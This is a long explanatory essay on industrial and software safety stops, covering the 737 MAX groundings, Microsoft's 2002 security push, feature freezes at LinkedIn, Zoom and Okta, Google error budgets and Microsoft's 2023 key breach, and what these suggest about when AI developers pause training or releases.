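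When The Air Current compared the two groundings, the MAX's had already lasted more than ten times as long as the DC-10's and had cost Boeing "some $20 billion and climbing". Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to fix the aircraft before a second crash, but that reason was much easier to see afterwards. In November 2018, a grounding would have been a certain and immediate expense, while another crash was only a possibility.

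### The MAX 9 and the limit on production

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 three miles above Oregon. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of panel, while other versions of the MAX continued to fly.

FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), a log of the agency's decisions, shows how the criteria for returning the aircraft to service became stricter. The FAA at first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, and on 8 January it said it had approved a way for airlines to comply. A day later, Boeing was revising its instructions in response to criticism. The FAA then asked for more data and had airlines inspect 40 aircraft as a trial. On 24 January, 18 days after the grounding, it approved a process that all 171 aircraft had to complete before carrying passengers again.

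If the FAA had announced a three-day stop, it would have ended with instructions that the FAA soon found inadequate. Boeing and the airlines had an obvious interest in a quick return, but neither could declare the inspections good enough.

Inspections could find a badly fitted panel, but they couldn't prevent the factory from fitting another one badly. On 24 January, the FAA therefore also refused to let Boeing increase production of any version of the MAX. Boeing was building about 30 a month and had wanted to build more, according to Fortune (2024). Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024) called this an "unprecedented intervention in production schedules" in their Reuters article *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. Boeing could continue at its current rate without stopping any existing work, so the measure was what AI labs call pacing.

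The weeks that followed allow a rough comparison between talking about safety and limiting production. On 27 February the FAA held an all-day safety discussion with Boeing's leaders at its headquarters. Afterwards the FAA demanded a plan within 90 days, and in May Boeing delivered one that promised better training, clearer work instructions, and closer supervision of suppliers. Boeing had already committed in 2019 to a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, and five years later the FAA was still telling it to mature that system.

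For as long as the production limit applied, Boeing lost the extra sales it had hoped for, so it had a reason to satisfy the FAA even if people forgot the meeting or broke their promises. The agency also sent more inspectors to the factory, and a six-week audit found violations of the rules on manufacturing processes and on the handling and storage of parts. Senior officials then met Boeing weekly to review its figures.

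The exit criteria were much vaguer than the DC-10's, however. The FAA's public updates referred to milestones but didn't give a defect rate at which Boeing could build more aircraft. In December 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, reported progress but said that Boeing still needed "a fundamental cultural shift". Judging whether a company's culture has shifted far enough is much harder than checking a bearing every 100 hours. The available evidence shows that the limit kept pressure on Boeing, but not how much safer its aircraft became.

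The limit also spread its costs less evenly than the DC-10 order had. Airlines and suppliers had planned on more MAX aircraft, and they bore the cost of a problem that most of them hadn't caused. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, had no such limit. Grounding a type of aircraft puts competing airlines in a similar position, but it leaves the manufacturer at a disadvantage to other manufacturers.

### The military stand-down, at sea and in Boeing's factory

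In June 2018, four months before the first 737 MAX crash, Ed Pierson asked Boeing for something close to a military stand-down. Pierson, a former Navy squadron commander, was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, employees were working consecutive weekends, and 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside.

Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to say that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass procedures. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," Pierson wrote, and recommended temporarily closing the production line so that workers could regroup and finish the aircraft outside before returning to those inside. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and the schedule second. Production continued,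 and Pierson retired in August.

A shutdown probably wouldn't have prevented either crash, because the committee traced them largely to the design of MCAS and to mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. But Pierson's experience illustrates the lack of stop authority. Although Pierson had been a commanding officer in the Navy, at Boeing Pierson could only recommend a stop to the person who was also responsible for delivering the aircraft.

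Pierson's proposal also differed from the Navy's usual one-day stand-down because it would have kept the line closed until workers had cleared a particular backlog. This would have dealt with part of the problem directly. A single day of discussion would have left the same tired people with the same 38 aircraft to finish and one less day to finish them.

The benefits of a day's reflection may also fade, perhaps within the three months or so that the Naval Safety Center estimated. The DC-10's inspections would continue even after people stopped worrying. The 1979 rules required mechanics to check the rear of each pylon every 100 flight hours, so they would check an aircraft that flew eight hours a day about seven times in those three months.

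A short stand-down can still be worthwhile if people use it to report hazards they haven't had time to raise. It works best when they can fix the problem that day, such as by tightening a bolt or correcting a checklist. Overwork and poor training will continue afterward unless somebody with control over budgets and schedules changes them.

When a frontier developer halts its own training, its managers have to do the jobs of both Boeing and the FAA. They can follow the DC-10's exit criteria by specifying which repairs must come before a restart and which checks must continue after it. But they can't order their competitors to stop, as the order that grounded eight competing airlines on the same morning did, which is one reason some people want governments to have the power to block AI training or release.

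## Microsoft's Windows security push of 2002

In February 2002, Microsoft stopped normal work on Windows, though no regulator could have required it to. For about two months, engineers looked for security flaws instead of finishing the next version. Bill Gates, the company's chairman, called this a "stand-down" and put its cost at more than $100 million. Because Microsoft chose to stop and paid for it, the push is a closer precedent for an AI lab than any grounding.

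### The pressure to stop

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, spread through computers running Microsoft's software. Steve Lipner, who managed the company's response, recalls it as "pretty awful and chaotic" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard remembers that the worms made some customers reconsider using the company's web server. SecurityWeek reports that security incidents in those years led to so many calls that Microsoft had to bus engineers to its support centre to help answer them.

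Microsoft had hoped that Windows XP, launched in October 2001, would be more secure. Lipner said in *OWASP AppSec Research 2010 Keynote 2 by Lipner* (2010) that the two worms and a flaw in XP itself ended that hope. Microsoft announced the XP flaw on 20 December, according to *Programming Windows*, a history of the product. The company issued 60 security bulletins in 2001, warning customers of flaws and telling them how to fix them, according to Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002).

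On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all full-time employees a memo on "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that great features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software, so when adding features conflicted with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo in full, and eWeek's *Microsoft's About-Face* quoted this passage at length. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance than the earlier two because it came from the top.

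Microsoft began planning the push before the memo. In November and December 2001, it tried a stand-down on a smaller product, the .NET Common Language Runtime, which runs other programs and checks some of what they do. The runtime's team put between one and two thousand people on security alone until they felt the product was safe enough to ship. In Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner says this worked "pretty well". His group adapted the method for Windows and, in December, won senior managers' support for a schedule.

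Lipner later described the approval as less orderly. He had pitched the idea to a director, a boss and a vice president, and "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no", yet the Windows division was pausing development. The plan already existed when Gates's memo arrived at about that point, but the memo would have made cancelling it embarrassing.

### How the push worked

In January the organisers wrote training materials and checklists, and built a database in which each file in Windows would have an individual developer's sign-off. In the last week of the month, about four staff trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows. Program managers, developers and testers took different courses. The trainers filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days, according to the company history quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus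 on security*.

On 1 February everyone stopped other work and began with threat models. A threat model sets out what an attacker might want from a piece of software, how the attacker could get it, and what prevents the attack. For example, a part of Windows might receive documents over a network and print them. An attacker might try to take over the machine by sending a document much longer than the program expects. If nothing checks the length, the engineers have found a gap, and they know which code to read first.

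In a buffer overrun, a program reserves room for, say, 200 characters, an attacker sends 2,000, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. If the excess overwrites the record of what the program should do next, the attacker may be able to make the machine run hostile code.

The threat models also helped the team set priorities, some of them unexpected. Windows came with sample code for outside programmers to copy. None of it ran as part of Windows, but Lipner's team put it at the top of the review list because programmers would copy any flaw into their own products.

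Engineers then reviewed the code, attacked the software themselves, and looked for design changes that would limit the damage from errors they had missed. One change concerned DLLs, files of shared code that programs load when needed. Windows had searched for a DLL in the user's current folder before its own system folder, so an attacker who planted a file with the right name among the user's documents could get Windows to run it. The team reversed the search order so that a planted file would do nothing even if the protections meant to keep it out failed.

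Other changes turned off features that most customers didn't need, or ran them with fewer privileges. These changes made Windows less convenient. Lipner tried to copy files to a shared folder on a test machine and got "Access Denied", because the new default let other computers read the folder but not write to it.

The organisers of the push were not well prepared. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that they were only "one step ahead of the developers at every turn" and that their threat-modelling methods were immature. Lipner thought one of the biggest mistakes was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, specialists who break into systems to find weaknesses, because most developers weren't going to be good at it.

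### When the stop ended

Microsoft had announced a one-month halt, but the stand-down took nearly twice that long, Gates wrote in an email to customers that July, which a reader forwarded to the mailing list of KCLUG, a Linux users' group. Thurrott says it took 10 to 12 weeks. The overrun is some evidence that Microsoft cared about more than appearances, since it could have declared success on 1 March.

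The exit criteria were partly a matter of judgement, however. Lipner says that by the end of March the team had made some design changes, started to fix the flaws it had found, and "understood what we needed to do". Engineers completed many of the repairs after returning to their normal schedule. The DC-10 also went back into service before everything on its list was finished, but passengers boarded it when the grounding ended, whereas customers wouldn't get the new Windows for another year.

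Microsoft's central security team used that year to add a second check, a Final Security Review. In late 2002 and early 2003, the team assessed whether the software was secure enough for customers. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, say this review significantly changed which features were on by default.

According to Thurrott, the halt covered the next server version, later named Windows Server 2003, and the coming service packs for Windows XP and Windows 2000. A service pack is a bundle of repairs for software that customers already have, so some customers had to wait longer for fixes while engineers looked for more problems.

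Other teams, including those for Office, the database SQL Server and the email system Exchange, held stand-downs between March and July, each lasting one to two months. Microsoft staggered them, so it never had to stop work on all its major products at once, and a small group of security specialists could help each team in turn.

### Who paid

Fisher (2002) explained in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* that Gates's figure of more than $100 million was mostly the cost of the halt in coding. The number of people involved is less certain. Gates said the company had put the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold, while David Thompson, a Windows vice president, gave the same $100 million for close to 5,000 people in a talk reported by NT Compatible. The cost per person is about $12,000 on Gates's numbers and $20,000 on Thompson's. Thompson's seems more plausible for two months of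 an engineer's time, and Gates's count may include people who attended the training but stopped work for less than the full period.

Either way, most of this money was salary Microsoft would have paid anyway. The main loss was the other work those people would have done, which contributed to a delay in the new server software. Microsoft had first hoped to release it by the end of 2001, then in the first half of 2002. In March 2002 it moved the date to the second half of the year, partly because of the security work, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server*. The software went on sale on 24 April 2003.

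The push can't account for the whole delay. The release had already slipped once before work stopped, and it came almost ten months after the end of June 2002, a gap about five times as long as the halt. Repairs resulting from the push would explain some of the extra time. Directions on Microsoft (2002), an independent analyst firm, suspected that other development problems were also to blame. Outsiders have reason to be careful when a safety stop is given as the explanation for a late product, because it is a respectable one.

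The same firm expected the delay to hurt Microsoft and its business partners most, because both were counting on the new version to persuade customers to upgrade. Customers could keep using Windows 2000.

### Why Microsoft could do it

Steve Ballmer had replaced Gates as chief executive by 2002, but Gates, as chairman and chief software architect, could still settle arguments about what Windows engineers should work on. Lipner and Howard write that the pushes would have been "much more difficult" without active support from top management, because the work disrupted every team's plans.

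The people who had to stop also worked in one division, so no other team could keep adding features to the same product. The division's head, Brian Valentine, told *Programming Windows* that Gates, Ballmer and the Windows chief Jim Allchin regarded Valentine as "ultimately responsible" for Windows Server 2003. The managers who had to deliver Windows agreed to the stop, whereas Ed Pierson at Boeing could only ask for one from the manager who had to deliver the aircraft.

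Bruce Schneier, a well-known critic of Microsoft's security record, wrote in Schneier on Security that a month of training wouldn't make the company's products secure, but that it had the resources to tackle the problem and a monopoly that made its efforts matter. The monopoly also made stopping less risky commercially. A business that ran on Windows was unlikely to replace it just because the next version came two months late, but it might well have considered replacing a web server that kept getting infected. This made the commercial risk of carrying on unusually easy to see.

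The timing also helped, because the new version was already functionally complete and in testing when the push began. Lipner and Howard call this "a historical accident". Most of the features engineers stopped working on were nearly finished.

Few of these conditions hold for a frontier AI developer. It may have a determined chief executive and a single research division, but its rivals can release a better model during a two-month stop, and customers can switch to it much more easily than a company can replace Windows. A lab that halts training also has to pay for idle chips as well as salaries. Windows engineers also had the advantage of searching their millions of lines of code for familiar errors, such as buffer overruns, using crude methods that could be taught in half a day.

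### Fewer bulletins, and then Blaster

The push did not immediately reduce the number of security bulletins. By mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 that year and was on course to pass its 2001 total of 60. Most customers were still running software released before the push, so the count is weak evidence of whether the push worked.

Windows Server 2003 is a fairer test. In *Security Progress at Microsoft*, a Microsoft employee compared its first 320 days on the market with the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server. The number of bulletins rated "critical" or "important" fell 78%, from 40 to 9. A later comparison, in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, a fall of 61%. Lipner and Howard count only one bulletin affecting the web server in two years, and that flaw was in a component that customers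 had to choose to install.

Using equal periods prevents the older product from looking worse just because it had more time to accumulate bulletins. But Microsoft had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so its own staff rated the old bulletins later. The two products also came out three years apart, and the number of flaws that outsiders report depends on how many people are looking and how many customers have installed the software. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that the samples were small and that it was "premature" to draw firm conclusions.

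Microsoft also compared SQL Server over 24 months and Exchange over 18 months, before and after the service packs that contained the results of their own pushes. An advantage of these comparisons is that each follows the same product. But researchers may have found the easiest flaws in the earlier period, in which case the number would have fallen somewhat even without a push.

A drop from 40 to 9 is still large, and it would take a lot of bias to produce all of it. But the count doesn't measure harm, and a single flaw is enough for a worm to spread.

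In August 2003, less than four months after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, the Blaster worm spread across the internet. It exploited a buffer overrun in the code that Windows uses to handle requests from other computers. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw. The push had trained people to find this type of error, but they missed this one in code that a developer should have signed off.

Blaster shows that a signature on a file guarantees little about its security. The signature recorded that somebody had checked the code, but even a careful reviewer can miss a buffer overrun. Blaster doesn't prove that the push failed, though, because nobody knows how many other worms would have appeared if engineers hadn't removed the flaws they found.

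Lipner's team had expected to miss some errors. After the push, it built Windows Server 2003 with a compiler setting that detects many buffer overruns as they happen and stops the program before hostile code can run. This doesn't remove the flaw, but it greatly reduces an attacker's chances of exploiting it. For hazards that inspectors often overlook, this kind of protection may be more useful than another month of inspection.

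*What security push?*, from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, asked what the $100 million spent on the push had achieved, given the flaws that were still turning up years later. It repeated a Microsoft employee's estimate, which it couldn't confirm, that each major flaw cost the company close to $1 million in staff time, repairs and dealing with customers. At that rate, the push had to prevent about 100 major flaws to pay for itself. If the push accounted for all 31 fewer bulletins in Windows Server 2003's first 320 days, Microsoft would have recovered nearly a third of the cost from one product in less than a year. The calculation leaves out savings to customers, who bore most of the damage from worms.

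### From a stand-down to a routine

Blaster helped prompt another big security project. Soon after the worm struck, Microsoft asked Todd Wanke, who had managed the daily work on Windows Server 2003, to run a new service pack for Windows XP. Wanke told *Programming Windows* that the original idea was to turn on the firewall, which blocks unsolicited connections, and ship the result. He expected this to take three months. But early tests showed that the firewall interfered with other programs, and executives added further goals. Service Pack 2 took more than a year.

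Windows XP Service Pack 2 was probably worth the wait. A Microsoft vice president said in InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* that in its first nine months it had half as many critical vulnerabilities as Windows XP Service Pack 1 or Windows 2000 Professional. Its firewall, which is on by default, also protects people against flaws that nobody has found yet, a benefit that vulnerability counts don't measure.

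Meanwhile, Microsoft was turning the push into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). At a meeting of senior leaders in 2004, Ballmer ended the discussion early by saying that the company was going to do it and wouldn't discuss it any more. The SDL became mandatory on 1 July for nearly all Microsoft software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to the internet. (Games for very young children were exempt.)

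Under the SDL, engineers do the work of the push at the stage where it is most useful:

| Stage of development | What the SDL requires |
|---|---|
| Planning | The central security team assigns an adviser to the product |
| Design | Engineers write threat models and limit what attackers can reach |
| Coding | They follow secure coding rules, scan the code with automatic tools and feed the software malformed data |
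| Testing | They hold a security push, including a review of old code |
| Before release | The central team carries out the Final Security Review |
| After release | Engineers study each reported flaw and change the process to prevent others like it |

Threat modelling gains the most from starting security work earlier. In 2002 engineers wrote threat models when the product was almost finished and a bad design was expensive to change. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL because it shows engineers where to focus design work, code review and testing. Bug counts understate its value because they can't include the flaws it prevents.

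The Final Security Review gave people outside the product team a formal say before release, but management still decided whether to ship, so the reviewers did not quite have the power the FAA has over an aircraft. As Lipner and Howard describe it, the review gives top management a picture of how well the software would withstand an attack, not just a pass or fail. If reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to correct the cause.

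The early fall in security bulletins came mainly from the 2002 push, the first Final Security Review and the safer defaults that both produced, though Microsoft has tended to credit the SDL with all its progress. Lipner and Howard present the figures for Windows Server 2003, SQL Server and Exchange as a comparison of software before and after the SDL, but all three had their stand-downs in 2002, two years before the SDL became mandatory, and Windows Server 2003 was already on sale when it did. Service Pack 2 also came from a special effort, most of it before July 2004.

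The case for the SDL rests on later tests, cited by Lipner, in which the researcher Dan Kaminsky fed malformed files to versions of Office. He found almost 100 bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. The Office team had held its own stand-down in 2002, while Office 2003 was in development, so on this evidence many bugs either survived the stand-down or entered the code after it. Six years of the SDL seem to have removed most of them. The comparison slightly overstates the SDL's effect, because Microsoft had adopted this kind of testing by 2005 and would have found many of the same bugs before Kaminsky did.

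A stand-down is also better suited to fixing old code than to preventing mistakes in new code. By 2002 Windows contained years of code by people who had never had security training, and work on new features would seldom have led anyone back to it. Stopping that work was a good way to clear the backlog, and the SDL kept a shorter push in its testing stage partly for this purpose. But engineers start writing new code, with new mistakes, as soon as a stand-down ends. Microsoft would have needed repeated stand-downs to achieve what annual training, automatic scans and early threat models did as part of normal work.

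The push probably made the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) possible. It gave thousands of engineers the same training in a week, showed the organisers which of their methods were poor, and produced results to take to Ballmer two years later. A permanent process can also weaken, and Microsoft began a second company-wide reform after serious security failures in 2023.

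## Software feature freezes, 2011 to 2025

A company that runs its software as an online service can stop adding features more cheaply than Microsoft could in 2002, because subscribers keep using and paying for the service while engineers make repairs. Anthropic had the same advantage when it froze most new features in 2026. LinkedIn, Zoom and Okta each froze features for two or three months, though LinkedIn's freeze had little to do with security.

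### LinkedIn, Zoom and Okta

In late 2011, after listing its shares that May, the professional network LinkedIn reportedly stopped feature work for about two months to rebuild the systems its engineers used to develop and release code. Business Insider's *Here's How LinkedIn Delivered Another Killer Quarter* (2013) credits the rebuild with letting the company update its products twice a day instead of once every two weeks.

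In February 2012 LinkedIn (2012) reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2011 was 105% higher than a year earlier. IT Brief (2012) reported that LinkedIn's shares rose 9% in after-hours trading. In the results announcement, LinkedIn said it had completed the latest phase of the rebuild but did not mention that it had halted work on features. Quarterly spending on product development had doubled in a year to $42 million, but LinkedIn's existing products brought in $168 million that quarter.

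LinkedIn forecast revenue of $840 million to $860 million for 2012 and took in $972 million. In a letter to shareholders, LinkedIn (2013) attributed that year's faster product innovation to the new systems. The systems may well have helped, but the effect is hard to see in revenue growth, which slowed from 115% in 2011 to 86% in 2012, as it often does when a company gets bigger.

Zoom froze its features because it had grown too fast. The video-calling company grew from 10 million daily users in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, according to Neowin's *Zoom to fix security and privacy issues in 90-day feature freeze*. It had designed the product mainly for businesses, but teachers were now holding classes on it. According to Bernoff's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan takes a step in the right direction* (2020), critics had found that Zoom quietly installed a server on people's devices, sent data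 to Facebook and tracked whether users were paying attention. They also found that it had wrongly claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a call can decrypt it.

On 1 April 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Yuan, announced that the company would add no new features for 90 days while it fixed its existing ones. Within a week, Zoom had set up a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, as an outside adviser (Zoom, 2020). Yuan also began holding weekly public webinars to answer questions, so outsiders could follow the work as it happened.

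Three weeks into the freeze, Zoom (2020) released version 5.0 of its software. This was consistent with the freeze because the main change was stronger encryption for meeting data in transit. The change did not provide the end-to-end encryption that Zoom had claimed, because that depends on who holds the keys rather than how strong the cipher is.

Zoom probably lost few customers because of the freeze. Its daily users had already grown twentyfold with the existing features, and the greater commercial risk was that schools and companies would stop trusting it. Bernoff also noted that Zoom made its money from subscriptions, not advertising, so it didn't need to treat users' data this way. If so, Zoom could give up some of the offending practices without losing much income.

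In October 2023 attackers broke into Okta's customer support system, an especially embarrassing failure for a company that manages logins for thousands of other organisations. David Bradbury, its chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that people at Okta had always faced the question "are we a security company or are we an identity company?" In early November the executives put security first and paused product development for 90 days.

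That pause delayed product launches but did not necessarily stop all work on the products. On a call with investors on 29 November, Okta said it would push back the launch dates of recently announced products by about 90 days. It made an exception for Okta Privileged Access, a product for controlling a company's most powerful accounts, which went on sale that same week. According to Cybersecurity Dive, staff were also reviewing the applications, hardware and suppliers that the company used, as well as Okta's own code.

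Todd McKinnon, Okta's chief executive, gave analysts a partly cultural reason for the freeze. He argued that nothing makes a priority clearer to everyone than a 90-day sprint, according to Insider Monkey's *Okta, Inc. (NASDAQ:OKTA) Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. An analyst, John DiFucci, began to ask whether Okta would do the 90 days "and then just keep going". McKinnon replied that Okta had always had a huge focus on security, which is a little hard to reconcile with the need for a sprint.

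By the end of February 2024, Okta had announced that it would require every administrator to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password, and that it had restricted access to its support portal, according to Axios' *Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack* (2024). Both changes were permanent and removed known hazards. Okta sells this kind of login, so the changes also suggest how much it had previously left to its customers' discretion.

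Zoom and Okta both chose 90-day freezes, roughly one financial quarter. That length is easy to explain to investors and limits the cost in advance, but a freeze that ends on a set date may end before the problems are fixed.

### A freeze set by rule

Zoom and Okta froze feature work after embarrassing failures, but only once executives had decided the failures were bad enough. Google's engineers make that decision in advance. They set a reliability target for a service and call the amount of failure it permits an error budget. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service may fail for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes, and releases stop once it has used them.

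In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game whose error budget is measured in failed requests instead of minutes. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. A team that exceeds the budget must halt all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

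Without an error budget, colleagues would argue before every risky launch. A product manager wants to release a feature, an engineer who gets called out when the service fails wants to wait, and neither can prove the other wrong. With an error budget, they agree on the limit before anyone knows whose feature it will delay. The agreement also constrains the engineer, because releases go ahead as planned while the service is meeting its target.

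*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) shows how such a freeze ends, with the example of an imaginary service that uses half its budget on routine background errors. For the online game, that would be 500 errors every four weeks. If a faulty release caused another 700 one afternoon, the total would reach 1,200, over the budget of 1,000, and releases would stop. If nothing else changed, they would stay stopped for four weeks, until that afternoon dropped out of the period being counted.

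Engineers can shorten the freeze by fixing other faults. If they got rid of all the background errors at once, the total would fall by about 125 a week and reach 1,000 in 11 days. The team that wants to launch its feature therefore has a reason to help with repairs.

The weakness is that the freeze would end even if nobody repaired anything. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in the software, so a service will usually fail less often during a freeze. Once the figures recover, releases resume, and the next faulty one can do the same damage. To address this, the policy has a separate rule that if a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and take on at least one top-priority repair that addresses the root cause.

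Managers still have some discretion, mostly over what engineers do during a freeze. As Thurgood's policy is written, releases stop whatever the cause, but the team may sometimes keep building features to release later:

| What used up the budget | May the team keep building features? |
|---|---|
| A bug in the service, or a mistake in following a procedure | No, it must work on reliability |
| A network failure across the whole company | Yes |
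| Another team's service, if that team has already frozen its releases | Yes |
| Load tests or authorised attempts to break in | Yes |
| Errors that counted against the budget but affected no users | Yes |

If people disagree about the count or what it requires, the chief technology officer decides. An officer who badly wants a launch could rule that the network was to blame, but this means overriding a written rule in front of the people who agreed to it, which is harder than never calling a stop. Even at Google, a freeze isn't routine. Google Cloud (2018) calls it the "canonical response" to a run of bad releases, but also says it can be seen as a last resort.

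Error budgets work because failed requests are frequent, easy to count and not very serious on their own. A company would not set an error budget for stolen master keys, because even one theft is serious. A budget also protects only what it measures, and a company that concentrates on preventing outages may neglect security.

### What Microsoft stopped in 2021

After a large outage of its cloud services in 2021, Microsoft stopped manually replacing its signing keys. Software uses a signing key to create the digital tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone who steals the key can pose as other people. Companies replace keys regularly to limit how long a stolen one stays useful. Microsoft had not finished building a system to replace the keys automatically, and a key from 2016, due for retirement in March 2021, continued to work.

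In May and June 2023 hackers used that key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the hackers to the Chinese government. The board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or finished automating their replacement. Microsoft had in effect paused a safety routine without setting criteria for ending the pause, which was still in force two years later.

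The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of another flaw, Microsoft's systems also accepted it for business and government accounts. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert its staff had built on a detailed log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. British victims didn't have the log, which made it harder for their government to check Microsoft's account.

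The board found Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted Gates's 2002 memo about choosing security over features and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider something close to another stand-down, in which teams would give feature development lower priority across the company's cloud infrastructure and products until they had made "substantial security improvements", so that feature and security work wouldn't compete for people and money.

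Unlike the FAA, the board couldn't order anyone to stop. Its exit criterion was also loose, since it set no threshold for a substantial improvement.

### Whether features stopped this time

Microsoft had already started a reform called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. On 3 May 2024, about a month after the board's findings came out, Microsoft's chief executive committed the whole organisation to the initiative. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella (2024) told employees to "Do security" if it conflicted with another priority.

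Nadella's instruction closely resembles Gates's, but in 2002 Windows engineers stopped their other work on a set date. Nadella instead wrote that security would "in some cases" come before releasing new features or supporting old systems, which leaves each team to recognise and resolve conflicts. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected to Microsoft's description of the initiative as the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history because, unlike in 2002, the company had not halted development of its core platforms.

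The new effort certainly used more labour. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, April 2025), a progress report, puts it at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. If 8,500 people stopped work for two months in 2002, that is about 22 times as much labour. Microsoft (2026) later raised the figure to 35,000 engineers. But these figures measure work on security, not work that stopped elsewhere. A company can reach such a total by hiring, or by taking a few hours a week from many more people who otherwise carry on as before.

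Microsoft's finances show no sign of a halt either. Revenue rose 16% and operating income rose 24% in the financial year that ended in June 2024, according to Microsoft's *2024 Shareholder Letter*. That year ended only two months after Nadella's memo, so the figures would have missed most of the effect of any freeze. Still, together with the memo's wording, they suggest that Microsoft at most postponed particular features and never stopped feature work as a whole.

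There is a reasonable case for that choice. In 2002 Microsoft could have Windows developers review Windows code, because the flaws were in code they had written. The failures of 2023 were in the systems that check identities across the cloud, and stopping work on a new Excel chart would free people who may know little about signing keys. The repairs have also taken years, and few companies could go that long without a new feature. The board's worry about competition for resources still applies to the teams that run those identity systems, because they also have features to build.

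The results so far are mixed. A November 2025 update, also titled *Securing our future* (2025), reported "steady progress in every area". Two years and eight months after the initiative began, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) stated that three objectives had reached their target, three were close, and twelve had made significant progress.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a large backlog of security work. The company had removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, such as servers and data stores. Logins that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password) covered 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. But 17% of the automated systems that build its software could still fetch components from unapproved sources. None of these figures measures whether attackers now succeed less often.

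### Why the backlog returns

Microsoft's 2002 push dealt with Windows code, but by 2023 the weak point was a cloud service the company had built since then. Some of what the board called drift was therefore a failure to apply an old principle to new systems.

After attacks in 2009 that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies, Google rebuilt much of its identity system. It began recording the credentials it issued so that it could recognise forgeries, and it replaced keys automatically where possible. The board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address this type of attack, so Microsoft can't blame its failure on bad luck or unusually skilled hackers.

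The better explanation is that the incentives behind the original backlog were still there. It was tempting to stop replacing keys after an outage, because an outage angers customers within minutes, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Giving away detailed logs would have reduced the revenue from selling them as an extra. Abandoned applications pile up because removing them takes engineers' time and wins no customers. A freeze gives people time to clear the backlog, but when it ends they go back to the same targets and bonuses, and a new backlog starts to form.

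Changes made during a freeze are most likely to last if nobody has to keep choosing them. LinkedIn's rebuild made it easier to release features, which everyone there already wanted to do. Okta's login rule applies to administrators whether or not they remember the breach. Automatic key replacement would have continued after the 2021 outage unless someone had switched it off. Training and good intentions are less likely to last because people have to keep renewing them while also working on the next launch.

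Microsoft has also tried to change incentives directly. Nadella's memo tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* reports that the company later made security a "Core Priority" in every employee's performance review. This goes further than the 2002 push, because bonuses will still motivate managers after the memory of the hack has faded. But Microsoft sets the milestones and writes the progress reports itself. In September 2023 it published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It admitted the error to the board that November, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

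## What AI developers promised about pausing, 2023 to mid-2026

From 2023, AI developers published rules on when they would stop training or releasing a model. They wrote these rules for disasters that hadn't happened yet, whereas Microsoft set its latest security milestones after hackers had read the State Department's email. Google's engineers likewise agree on error budgets before anyone knows whose launch will be delayed. But measuring whether a model could help somebody kill thousands of people is much harder than counting failed requests.

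### The promises of 2023 to 2025

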